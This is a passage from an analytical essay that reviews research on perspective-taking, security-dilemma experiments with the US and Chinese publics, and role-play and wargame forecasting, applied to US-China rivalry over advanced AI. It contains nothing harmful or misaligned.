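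In *Perspective taking reduces intergroup bias in visual representations of faces* (2021), Hutchings, Simpson and colleagues used the essay exercise with invented groups and a larger sample. They told 254 White students, at random, that they had a "green" or an "orange" personality, and asked each to write about a day in the life of someone of one type or the other. Each student then looked at 300 pairs of grainy faces and chose the face in each pair that looked more like that person. The researchers combined the chosen faces into composites and showed them to new participants. These participants found the faces from the students' own group more likeable and trustworthy, but the difference was smaller, though still present, when the students had taken the person's perspective.

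This result is harder to interpret because Hutchings and colleagues told the control students to be objective and to avoid getting caught up in the person's thoughts and feelings. That instruction may have made the control students colder, which would explain some of the difference. Officials normally receive neither instruction, so the better comparison is with people who write as they like, as in Galinsky and Moskowitz's control group.

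Gomide, Perez and Passoa (2024), in *Perspective taking reduces the correspondence bias*, successfully replicated a 2015 experiment on correspondence bias, the tendency to treat what people do as a sign of what they are really like, even when their situation could explain it. The 81 participants read an essay for or against meritocracy, supposedly written by a candidate in a selection process, and judged the candidate's real opinion. Those who had just been briefly trained to switch perspectives showed less of the bias than those who had answered a general-knowledge questionnaire.

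The training differed from the photograph exercise, and 81 people in four groups is a small sample, but this study bears more directly on attribution asymmetry than the others do. When a Chinese executive praises the Communist Party's AI plan, he may mean it, or he may be saying what his position requires. An analyst should keep both possibilities in mind. If the training taught her to discount everything such executives said, she would misjudge the ones who were sincere.

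None of these studies was a direct replication of Galinsky and Moskowitz, which would give several hundred people the same photograph, instructions and questionnaires. Based on their evidence, the exercise probably makes people describe a member of another group more kindly a few minutes later, at least when they have no stake in the matter. Its effect on implicit racial bias seems close to zero.

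### Whether imagining makes people more accurate

A kinder description of a rival is of little use to an intelligence analyst if it is wrong. Galinsky and Moskowitz did not compare their students' beliefs about the elderly with what elderly people are like, so a fall in stereotyping could have made those beliefs more or less accurate. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested accuracy directly in 25 experiments. They began by describing some of the tests to 336 people and asking them to predict the results. About 68 percent expected that telling participants to take the other person's perspective would improve their accuracy, and 16 percent expected it to reduce their accuracy.

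In the first 15 experiments, participants guessed strangers' emotions from their faces, eyes or posture, or tried to spot fake smiles or lies. Those told to take the other person's perspective said they had tried harder to do so, and they took longer to answer. Yet they were slightly less accurate than participants given no such instruction (d = −0.26).

In the next nine experiments, participants knew more about the person they were judging. They predicted the tastes and opinions of a romantic partner, or of a stranger they had just talked to. Perspective-takers' predictions were, on average, slightly further from the partner's real answers than other participants' predictions were (a difference of 0.16). The instruction made no significant difference on two other measures of accuracy.

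One of the nine was a little closer to professional life. In pairs, 101 MBA students played either a manager who expected a promotion or the senior partner who had doubts about him. They talked for 20 minutes and then estimated how likely the other person thought the promotion was. Perspective-takers' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points in one comparison and 25 in the other, compared with 21 and 22 for the control group. The perspective-takers were less accurate both times, but neither difference was statistically significant.

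The pooled effect across all 25 experiments was −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13). At that size, about 59 percent of people without the instruction would do better than the average perspective-taker. Results varied between experiments. Perspective-takers were significantly worse at spotting fake smiles in one experiment and significantly better in the next, which used the same test. It is therefore uncertain whether the instruction does harm in any particular task, but this many experiments should have revealed any worthwhile general benefit.

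The exercise did change how people thought. In one task, participants read that a girl had put her violin in a blue container and gone outside, and that her sister had then moved it to a red one without her knowing. When asked where the girl would look first, perspective-takers put less weight on the red container. The researchers had designed this story so that a less self-centred answer would also be more accurate.

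Outside such stories, accuracy depends on what people use in place of their own view. As a rough model, a guess about someone else is a weighted average:

guess = w × own view + (1 − w) × mental picture of the other person

Suppose an American official rates the importance of reaching superintelligence first at 9 out of 10, and her mental picture of Chinese leaders suggests they would rate it at 3. If she weights the two equally, she guesses that their rating is 6. After the exercise, she gives her own view only a quarter of the weight and guesses 4.5. Her error falls from 2 points to 0.5 if the leaders' real answer is 4, but rises from 1 point to 2.5 if it is 7. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that they agreed. Epley warns in Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise* that thinking carefully about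 another side's perspective magnifies the consequences of a mistaken belief about it.

Hutchings and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results with those of Galinsky and Moskowitz, whose perspective-takers saw more of themselves in other people. They think that taking a perspective disrupts people's default way of thinking. With an out-group, the default is to exaggerate how different its members are, so the exercise makes them seem more similar. Where the default is to assume that others know what you know, as with the violin, it makes them seem more different. If so, the same workshop could make an official who finds Chinese leaders alien more prone to mirror imaging, and a colleague who assumes they think like Americans less prone to it.

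The last of the 25 experiments compared imagining a partner's view with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a scale from −3 to 3. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements, and the partner answered in words without giving a number.

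| Preparation | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Writing about the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Writing about their partner's day made people's average error significantly larger. Asking their partner reduced the error, but only for the statements the couple had discussed. The couples had been together for ten years on average, and few American officials know Xi Jinping that well. A rival government also has reasons to lie that a spouse usually lacks.

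The evidence on whether perspective-taking raises confidence is mixed. Perspective-takers were less confident than the control group when judging strangers, and there was no clear difference when they judged people they knew something about. Eyal and colleagues write that perspective-taking raised confidence in the last experiment, but the rise from 12.6 to 13.5 was not statistically significant. The more useful finding is that confidence had little to do with accuracy. People who had just heard their partner's opinions on every statement were hardly more confident than people who had guessed. Officials may therefore leave a workshop feeling that they understand Beijing without being any better informed.

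People can also learn about another person by sharing that person's situation. In Zhou, Majka and Epley's *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (2017), participants guessed a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the same pictures. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate, but people greatly overestimated how well they could read a face. For an analyst, the nearest equivalent might be to read what a Chinese minister reads about American policy, as well as watch how he reacts. This would work only as far as she and the minister respond to the material in the same way.

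An instruction to imagine a rival's view might still help officials by prompting them to consider that view at all. These experiments could not detect such a benefit, because every participant, including those in the control groups, had to guess what somebody else thought or felt. An official drafting a rule on chip exports, by contrast, may never ask how Beijing will interpret it. Eyal and colleagues allow that perspective-taking could prompt a politician to use what she already knows about citizens' views, even if it would not make that knowledge more accurate. To test this with officials, researchers would have to ask them to write a policy, leave the rival's view out of the task, and see whether adding the instruction led them to anticipate reactions they would otherwise have missed.

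## Perspective-taking between competitors and rival states

Few people in those laboratory experiments stood to lose anything if the person they imagined did well. An American official who imagines being a Chinese AI minister does stand to lose, or believes she does, which may change what she imagines. A competitor's day may bring to mind bluffing, hoarding chips and cheating on agreements, rather than the walk and newspaper that a pensioner's day may suggest.

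### Why competition can reverse the effect

According to Abbe, Pierce and colleagues (2013) called perspective-taking a "relational amplifier" in *From Glue to Gasoline*. It helps people who are cooperating notice shared interests and trust each other, but it draws competitors' attention to threats. Perspective-takers in a competition became more willing to lie to the other party, apparently because they felt they had to protect themselves from someone selfish. Their distrust also spread, making them more willing to deceive in matters unrelated to the competition.

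Sun and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern among students in Zhejiang, China, who played a game in which they could send money to another player. Perspective-taking led them to send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In the competitive version, they expected less goodwill from the other player.

The perspective-takers' suspicion may have been justified. A student who sent less money in a competitive game may have realised that her opponent would keep it. The researchers measured trust and honesty, not how accurately participants judged their opponents, so the perspective-takers could have understood their opponents better than the other participants did.

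Even a correct understanding of a frightened rival can make a race more likely. Suppose an American official must decide whether to hold back a dangerous AI training run, while a Chinese official faces the same choice. She values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if only the United States goes ahead, 2 if both go ahead and 0 if only China does. If p is the chance that China holds back, then

value of holding back = 4p

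value of going ahead = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

She should hold back if p, the probability that the Chinese official holds back, is above two-thirds. At first she puts p at 0.7 and holds back, because the expected payoff is 2.8, against 2.7 for going ahead. Then she imagines his position, realises that he is afraid of an American run, and concludes that he is likelier to start one himself. This better understanding of him leads her to lower p to 0.5. Going ahead now looks better, by 2.5 to 2.0, so she joins the race.

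She could also use the same insight to reassure him. If she offered inspections that raised p to 0.8, holding back would be the better choice, 3.2 to 2.8. So the effect of perspective-taking may depend on whether rivals have a believable way to reassure each other.

### Bargaining and arms-race games

In *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart*, Gilin and colleagues (2013) had Canadian participants play several rounds of a simulated arms race against an "enemy", negotiating face to face and trying to maximise their own gains. Players who did more perspective-taking won more for themselves. When both players in a pair did it, the pair also earned more in total and reached more peaceful outcomes, according to Abbe.

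By contrast, players with more empathy, meaning concern for the other player, tended to lose out, and pairs with more empathy had fewer peaceful outcomes. All of these results are correlations, so people who readily take an opponent's perspective may simply be better negotiators. Still, the game is a counterexample to the idea that perspective-taking between competitors always makes matters worse. The players could talk, and they knew they would face each other again in the next round.

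Longmire and Harrison (2018) included this game in *Seeing Their Side Versus Feeling Their Pain*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which people's interests partly overlapped and partly conflicted. Perspective-takers did better for themselves across a wide range of such settings. The two sides gained jointly only when they saw the task as collaborative. Perspective-taking sometimes backfired, making people more self-interested by drawing their attention to where their interests diverged. Most participants were North American or European students and working adults. The results did not depend on whether the other party belonged to the participant's own social group, but findings about out-group members in experiments may not apply to foreign armies.

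Negotiations between people of different cultures produced a similar result. Lee and colleagues (2013) paired Chinese and Korean participants with Americans and Canadians, and those who took the other culture's perspective claimed more value for themselves without creating more for the pair. When both negotiators did so, the East Asians benefited more.

This kind of training might therefore help American or Chinese diplomats win concessions in talks about AI without producing a better agreement. The side that loses out may also be less willing to negotiate next time. Officials who attribute the other government's interest in talks to weakness, as some in both countries have, are unlikely to see negotiation as collaborative.

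Americans in particular often bring a fixed-pie bias to negotiations, assuming that the other side's interests oppose theirs on most or all issues. Abbe cites research in which this bias led US negotiators to seek less information about their counterparts' interests, judge those interests less accurately and overestimate their own understanding. An American with this bias might assume that any AI safety measure China wants is bad for the United States, even though neither government would want to lose control of its own systems.

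### The American and Chinese publics

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested perspective-taking on the US-China rivalry. In 2016 they ran parallel survey experiments with the public in both countries, using one imaginary conflict in the South China Sea and another in Hawaii. Both publics showed attribution asymmetry. It was stronger among Chinese respondents, who also viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

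The researchers asked some respondents to consider the other side's view before choosing a response. This made Americans more willing to answer Chinese de-escalation in kind, but made Chinese respondents more inclined to answer American de-escalation by escalating. In Abbe's account, the Chinese respondents saw a step back as a sign of weakness, and considering the American view strengthened their existing tendency to interpret American actions as displays of determination rather than signs of trust.

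Kertzer and colleagues conclude that international relations scholars have overstated the benefits of perspective-taking, which can backfire when people think a rival threatens their identity or goals. If Chinese officials reacted as the study's respondents did, they might conclude from an American offer to pause a training run that American laboratories were in trouble and that China should speed up.

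The most likely reason for the reversal is that people who set their own view aside have to rely on their picture of the other side, and the Chinese respondents' picture was hostile. Ames and colleagues (2012) found something similar when they studied US adults' views on military activity in the South China Sea. Participants preferred de-escalation but generally thought that Chinese citizens wanted China to escalate. Those who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that the Chinese shared their preferences, while those who felt different relied more on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and eager to dominate.

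Some Chinese respondents may also have given the answer that seemed most patriotic. Respondents who did not receive the instruction had the same reason to appear loyal, so this alone would not explain the instruction's effect. But being asked about America's view may have made those who did receive it more conscious of which side they were on.

The experiment could not show whether either public had become more accurate. The confrontations were imaginary, so there was no real American motive against which to check a Chinese respondent's judgment. Pressing a retreating rival may start a war, or the rival may keep retreating.

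By contrast, using replication data from surveys and experiments in China and the United States, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reports that perspective-taking reduced preferences for escalation, and that little of this reduction came from changes in how people perceived the security dilemma. An average reduction could coexist with the Chinese reaction to American de-escalation, but the conflict between the two analyses is a reason not to treat the reversal as a general feature of Chinese psychology.

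### After the change in American opinion

American views of China became much more hostile after 2016. Abbe cites Pew Research Center polling in which the share of Americans calling China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024. She suggests that Americans might now prefer escalation, much as the Chinese respondents did. If so, the instruction that made Americans more conciliatory in 2016 could make them more aggressive today.

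This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that the two publics reacted differently because one felt more threatened. They also differed in their news media, history and the power of their governments, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate these possible causes. The share of Americans with a favourable view of China rose from 14 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2026, although 71 percent still had an unfavourable one. If feeling threatened reverses the effect, the risk of a reversal may have been greatest around 2023 and 2024.

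Chinese opinion of the United States was still mostly unfriendly in 2025. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues found in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that only 17 percent of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a friend. But a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment, which suggests that many people who distrust America would still support making deals with it.

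*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports newer parallel experiments, run in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. Bell and Quek reminded respondents of factors that scholars expect to calm a security dilemma, including economic ties, nuclear weapons, the possibility of telling defensive weapons from offensive ones, and the dilemma's reciprocal nature. None of the reminders easily reduced the sense of threat. However, the experiments measured how threatening the rival seemed, not how people would respond if it backed down, so an American reversal remains untested. Researchers could test it by repeating the 2016 instruction and comparing Americans who call China an enemy with those who call it a competitor.

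### Treaties and party loyalty

Perspective-taking had a milder effect when Americans considered a treaty instead of a confrontation. Casler and Groves ran three waves of an experiment with 6,292 respondents for *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* (2023). They asked some respondents to take the perspective of the leader of China or India before giving their own opinion of a hypothetical treaty. Depending on the version, the treaty would require the United States to reduce carbon emissions or stop developing and producing tactical nuclear weapons.

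The instruction modestly increased support for the treaty overall, and the whole effect came from people with weak party ties, especially independents and moderate Republicans. The pattern held whether the partner was China or India, so imagining a rival's view does not automatically make people more hostile. Perhaps a treaty that could benefit both sides leads people to think about shared interests, as in the cooperative experiments, while a naval standoff leads them to think about winning.

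This is less encouraging for officials than it looks, because people who rise to senior posts in an American administration are often strong partisans, whose views barely changed. In a summary for The Journal of Politics, Casler and Groves also trace the effect mainly to warmer feelings towards the other country rather than to strategic calculation. A respondent could come to like China more, and therefore support the treaty, without becoming any better at predicting whether China would comply.

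### Guessing why someone else feels threatened

In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) measured accuracy directly, though with two domestic controversies instead of a foreign rival. She randomly assigned 839 Americans to think about either climate change or illegal immigration. Half described their own reactions by rating nine possible reasons for concern, such as physical harm or financial loss, and ten emotions, each from 0 to 100. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer.

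People worried about the issue had different concerns, so there was no single right answer. Landau-Wells condensed the nine ratings into three dimensions and drew a boundary around the answers of people who considered the issue at least moderately dangerous. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell inside that boundary. To estimate how accurate guesses would be by chance, she had a computer generate 500 sets of random answers.

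Guessers did better than chance on both issues, but only because of those who thought the issue dangerous themselves. Sharing that belief raised the odds of an accurate guess two to three times, and party and ideology did not explain the difference. People who did not share it were no more accurate than random answers, and in many cases less accurate. Their wrong guesses were still closer than random answers, which suggests that they were trying but misunderstood what worried people think.

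To test some scholars' belief that understanding a rival's emotions helps people understand its fears, Landau-Wells asked some participants to guess the emotions before the reasons for concern. The order made no significant difference to their accuracy.

People who shared the worry may have succeeded without perspective-taking, by reporting what they felt themselves. Everyone in the guessing half was told to think about others, so the experiment also cannot show whether the instruction helped. It does suggest that officials who don't share a rival's worries will find the task hardest. An American who sees nothing dangerous about her country's AI programme may sincerely try to list a Chinese official's fears and still list the wrong ones. A real rival would probably be harder to read than these strangers, because it may hide its reasons and because one leader's view is much harder to guess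 than the spread of opinion in a crowd.

Feeling similar to the other side may improve accuracy when people exaggerate the differences between them. Mor and colleagues (2019, cited in Abbe) found that American and British students overestimated how collectivist Chinese students were. American adults estimated Chinese values more accurately if they first thought about what they had in common with a Chinese student. On this topic, assuming similarity worked better than relying on a stereotype. The same assumption could mislead an analyst about the Politburo, whose members may have less in common with her than Chinese students do.

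### The case for strategic empathy

Many scholars and diplomats still recommend empathy between rivals, but they usually mean something slower and more deliberate than following a survey instruction. The historian Zachary Shore called it "strategic empathy" in *A Sense of the Enemy* (2014), and Landau-Wells places him among those who think its success depends on having enough information. The Quincy Institute's *The Geopolitics of Empathy* points out that this kind of empathy does not require agreeing with a rival.

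Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler proposed a more specific skill in 2008, "security dilemma sensibility". It is the ability to see that fear may explain a rival's military behaviour, including "the role that one's own actions may play in provoking that fear", and to respond to that understanding. An American official with this sensibility would ask which American decisions might have prompted China's AI spending before asking what China planned to do with the results.

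Baker (2019), in *The Empathic Foundations of Security Dilemma De-escalation*, argues that such empathy is necessary but not sufficient for two frightened states to calm a conflict. He interviewed former Obama administration officials about the easing of tensions between the United States and Iran from 2009 to 2016. In his account, key officials developed an understanding of Iran's position that contributed to policy changes and helped break the deadlock over its nuclear programme. Most explanations credit material pressure such as sanctions. Baker presents the case as a test of whether his idea is plausible rather than proof of what caused the change.

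Unlike the experiments above, the interviews provide evidence about real officials in a real dispute. But officials recalling a successful negotiation have reason to give their own insight some of the credit, and a single success cannot show how often equally empathic officials fail. Baker's definition also makes it hard to identify cases in which empathy did not help. Two other scholars described Bill Clinton as an empathic man who did not express his empathy at Camp David in 2000, where he failed to broker peace between Israel and the Palestinians. Baker counts such a failure to communicate empathy effectively as a failure of empathy itself. If every unsuccessful effort counts as insufficient empathy, no case could show that empathy was unnecessary or useless.

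Supporters have a good reply to the experiments on accuracy. Baker agrees that people can never be certain what an adversary thinks, and considers the search for perfect accuracy futile. An official can recognise that Xi Jinping might be afraid without knowing what he feels. If she had given that possibility no weight, raising her estimate to even one in five could lead her to look for evidence and make an offer she would otherwise have dismissed. Supporters can add that the survey respondents had no rival to reassure, whereas a diplomat can make an offer, watch the response and revise her opinion.

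They can also object that telling people to consider the other side's view is different from asking them what their own side has done to alarm it. Bell and Quek's experiments weaken this reply, because reminding participants that the dilemma is reciprocal did little to reduce their sense of threat. But the reminder was only a line in a survey, which is a poor substitute for years of dealing with a foreign government.

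Other scholars doubt that better understanding would change much. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma, which almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. If he is right, an American official may understand China's fears perfectly and still see no safe alternative to racing. His argument is a good reason to doubt that rivalry would fade if leaders understood one another, but understanding could still help competing states choose which weapons to build and which limits to accept.

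Security dilemma sensibility can also mislead if the rival is not afraid. British observers who attributed German hostility in the 1930s to fear of encirclement asked the question that Booth and Wheeler recommend but got the wrong answer. Booth and Wheeler write only that fear *might* play a role, so the observers' mistake was to treat a possibility as a conclusion. Van Jackson applies the idea to Washington and Beijing in APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, but he worries about whether either country's intentions are still defensive.

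### Taking a view and then checking it

Abbe accepts much of the evidence against perspective-taking but still considers the practice necessary, since officials cannot anticipate a competitor's decisions without some idea of how the competitor sees the situation. She describes a "perspective paradox", in which competition makes understanding the other side more important but also triggers biases that make it harder. She recommends what she calls active perspective seeking, in which officials treat their idea of the rival's view as an assumption, look systematically for information that could prove it wrong, and change their minds when they find it.

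An analyst who thinks Beijing would see an American pause in AI training as weakness could write down what she would expect to observe if that were true. For example, Chinese officials might start describing American laboratories as exhausted, or move more chips to their own largest projects. If they instead proposed a pause of their own, she would have reason to reconsider. Imagining the Chinese view would help her form a hypothesis and decide what to look for, but she would still need evidence from China to test it.

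Abbe thinks Chinese observers may have a slight advantage in understanding others. In one experiment, Chinese and American students followed a partner's instructions to move objects in a grid, though the partner could not see all of the objects. Sixty-five percent of the Americans asked for clarification or moved the wrong object at least once, while only one Chinese student did, and only once. A similar experiment found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese adults. Knowing which objects a partner can see is also very different from knowing what a government intends. In the 2016 surveys, the Chinese respondents were more suspicious of the rival than the Americans were.

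Abbe recommends that the United States teach officials about other cultures and the history of conflicts, send more of them to study abroad, and support foreign-language programmes. She also recommends recruiting more people from bicultural backgrounds, who are used to switching between frames of reference, and measuring applicants' need for closure, the desire to settle on an answer quickly and not revisit it. Her other recommendations are exercises such as the Army's "four ways of seeing" and slower decisions that leave time to correct mistakes.

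Language training has the most obvious value, because an analyst who reads Chinese can check her guesses against what Chinese officials write for each other. The case for selecting people by their need for closure is more tentative. In one study of conflict management, Americans with a high need for closure preferred a more competitive style, but the study found no such link among Chinese participants. Preferring a less competitive style also doesn't show that someone judges competitors accurately, and someone who is slow to settle on an answer may also be slow to accept a correct one.

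## Role-play and wargames as ways to predict a rival

An analyst who has written down her guess about Beijing may wait months for evidence that tests it. Meanwhile, she can ask several people to role-play the parties to the dispute and see whether they do what she expects.

Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, tried role-play in 1999, when the government was about to split up its state-owned competitor. Its executives played the managers of rival companies in a series of simulated electricity trades. They behaved so differently from how they expected the market to work that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told the forecasting researcher Kesten Green that the role-play had been right, "as we were to find out to our cost". *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with this story, though a company misled by a role-play would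 have had less reason to tell it.

### Thinking about a role and playing one

Most analysts already use role thinking, in which one person reads about a dispute, considers how each party sees it, and predicts what the parties will decide. In simulated interaction, each participant plays only one party, and the players work out a decision among themselves.

Green, for example, used role-play to simulate a real nurses' pay dispute. He put 110 people, mostly students without special knowledge of the case, in 22 groups of five, each with two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Participants read about their own role and adopted it before reading about the dispute. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character, and held formal meetings and private discussions, usually for 45 minutes to an hour. They could improvise as long as they stayed in role. Each group then picked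 the decision it had reached from a fixed list or, if it had not reached agreement, the decision its members thought would have followed. Eighteen of the 22 groups chose what the real hospital and union had agreed.

The point at which participants read their roles seems to matter. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001), a handbook chapter by the method's leading advocate, cites an experiment on a legal case in which pairs who read their roles first reached different outcomes from pairs who read them afterwards.

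To get a forecast, organisers repeat the session with new people and count how often each decision occurs. If four out of five sessions end in a strike, Armstrong would put the chance of a strike at 80 percent. He recommends about ten sessions, half of them using a differently worded description. Ten is still a small sample. If 60 percent of all such groups would strike, the share in ten sessions will typically be off by about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or 15 percentage points. Even the true share would only describe what players do, and the real parties may act differently.

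### The results

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested the usual advice to stand in the other person's shoes. They used nine real conflicts whose outcomes were already known. Twenty-seven naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, made 101 forecasts by role thinking, and 103 second-year organisational behaviour students made 107. The naval students were right 31 percent of the time and the second-year students 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. When groups of novices role-played the same conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60 percent of the time.

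The study had about a hundred forecasts in each group, so it could have missed a difference of several points between role thinking and guessing. But a benefit close to that of simulated interaction would have shown up.

Green had earlier compared forecasts from simulated interaction with those of game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), he combined results from eight conflicts. The figures below are percentages of correct forecasts.

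| Conflict | Guessing | Students' unaided judgment | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's deal with supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
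| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

An earlier version, Green's *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004), reported 32 percent accuracy for unaided judgment. On either figure, the game theorists did no better than students using their own judgment. This would have surprised most of the 77 people whom Green and Armstrong asked to predict the results, including academics, business school alumni and conflict managers. Their median guesses were 50 percent accuracy for game theorists and 40 percent for role-players. But the game theorists apparently did not build formal models, so the comparison tested their judgment rather than game theory.

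Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict is a series of moves and responses, and a forecaster who works alone has to predict each one. If she has a 75 percent chance of getting each of four moves right, her chance of getting the whole sequence right is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. Role-players produce the sequence by reacting to each other, so they don't have to predict it.

That explanation is plausible, but simulated interaction also uses more people than role thinking, takes longer and lets each person concentrate on one side. Extra time alone is unlikely to explain its greater accuracy, since the game theorists who spent 40 minutes or more on a forecast were no more accurate than those who spent less. Nobody has tested the effects of the other differences separately.

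### How much to trust them

Simulated interaction was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. The choice of conflicts is a bigger worry because, as Armstrong himself warned, researchers who test methods on past events may pick the ones that would surprise experts. In three of the eight conflicts, students using their own judgment did much worse than guessing, which suggests that those outcomes were surprising. Armstrong had introduced all three (the artists, the footballers and the appliance maker) in his earlier research.

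In the five conflicts that Green himself prepared, predictions from unaided judgment were correct 43 percent of the time on average, compared with 66 percent for simulated interaction. That advantage is still large, but only about half as large as in Armstrong's three conflicts.

Forecasters also chose from fixed lists of three to six possible decisions, and for six of the eight conflicts the researchers compiled the list after the conflict was over. An American official trying to predict how Beijing will respond to a new chip rule has no such list, and China may respond in a way that neither the official nor any colleague has thought of. Green acknowledged the problem and called for more tests on conflicts that were still unresolved.

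He also disguised the conflicts so that nobody could look up or remember the answer, but this prevented specialists from using what they knew. In 1975, Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates in a dispute over water. The disguised version called one of the countries "Midistan", so an expert on Iraq's leaders would have had little advantage over a marketing student. These studies therefore cannot show that role-players would do better than an analyst who has followed the Politburo for twenty years.

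The water dispute was also the only one of the eight that was between governments. Simulated interaction was right in nine of ten sessions, and the game theorists were right in six of eight forecasts. That difference is too small to mean much. When Green asked five people to compare the listed options with what had happened, most thought none matched it completely.

Role-play may suit AI policy less well than a pay dispute, because AI policy involves governments, laboratories, chip makers and allies. Armstrong expects role-play to work best with two parties. His main example of a conflict with many parties is the mock convention at Washington and Lee University, where students represent the states and interest groups that choose a presidential candidate. In the twelve cases where opinion polls were also available, the convention and the polls each predicted the nominee correctly eight times.

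Simulated interaction is a promising method, but almost all the evidence for it comes from its advocates, and no independent team appears to have reproduced the central result. Green wrote in 2005 that he could find no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's, and the same two men produced the 2011 study. Both have promoted the method. Armstrong told his business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that he had "never before encountered a forecasting method that produces such large improvements". In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a commentary on Green's first study, Armstrong argued that the study's design favoured game theory and that the true advantage of role-play was probably larger. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, answered other commentators' concerns and held to his conclusion. The results may still be right, and the gap is big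 enough that another team should be able to find it at low cost.

### What wargames add

A simulated interaction usually ends once the players reach a decision, whereas a wargame also plays out the consequences. This often takes several turns, with incomplete information and an umpire who rules on what each move achieves. Players may discover that their plan depends on an ally who refuses to help, or that they cannot tell who attacked them.

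These discoveries can be valuable even if the game's outcome is nothing like what would really happen. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that a wargame is valuable partly for how and why players reach their decisions, which is why the discussion afterwards matters so much. That discussion can teach an official about her own judgment, for example if she notices that she never considered a defensive explanation for a Chinese move.

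A wargame's outcome is weak evidence about a real adversary. Most games run only a few times, with different players and umpires each time. War on the Rocks adds that games give players "a strong bias toward action", whereas real governments often wait. Many games also use people from one's own side to play the rival. When Americans in Washington play the Chinese leadership, they are guessing what China would do. Simulated interaction has the same weakness, but Green could compare his players' decisions with what the real parties had done. Few wargames allow that comparison, because most depict crises that never happen.

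Supporters can point to games that made correct predictions. Armstrong recounts how senior American officers used role-play to test the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail. The president chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. Estimating how often such games are right would require collecting the forgotten ones as well.

### Games about the AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is one of the best documented games about AI rivalry. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players usually form four teams, two representing governments such as the United States and China and two representing technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose their policies and research spending without knowing one another's choices, and a facilitator decides the outcome.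 According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers found that companies generally end up racing, and that governments sometimes resort to military action when they think they are falling behind.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues built part of this result into the game. They write that they made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. The facilitator's judgment also matters. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris game played by twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He may have been right, but the players learned only how he expected China to react.

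Most of the 43 groups were in Britain or the United States, or met online, and many players already worked in AI or were training to do so. The published lessons come from three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They relied on memory, aided by records of only 17 games, and left the evaluations of players for a later publication.

RAND, an American research organisation, has reached more officials through its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which has run hundreds of exercises on crises involving advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing senior American officials who must advise the president, and nobody plays the rival.

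The exercise closest to the AI rivalry is "Two Moonshots", which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times and describe in their *Infinite Potential* report. Players first read intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, so they did not have to judge whether China was racing, as real officials would. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. These discussions provide a good deal of evidence about American thinking but little about China's.

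Two newer sets of exercises involved senior people but concerned other dangers. A third *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, with 119 officials, analysts and experts taking part. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members in a crisis.

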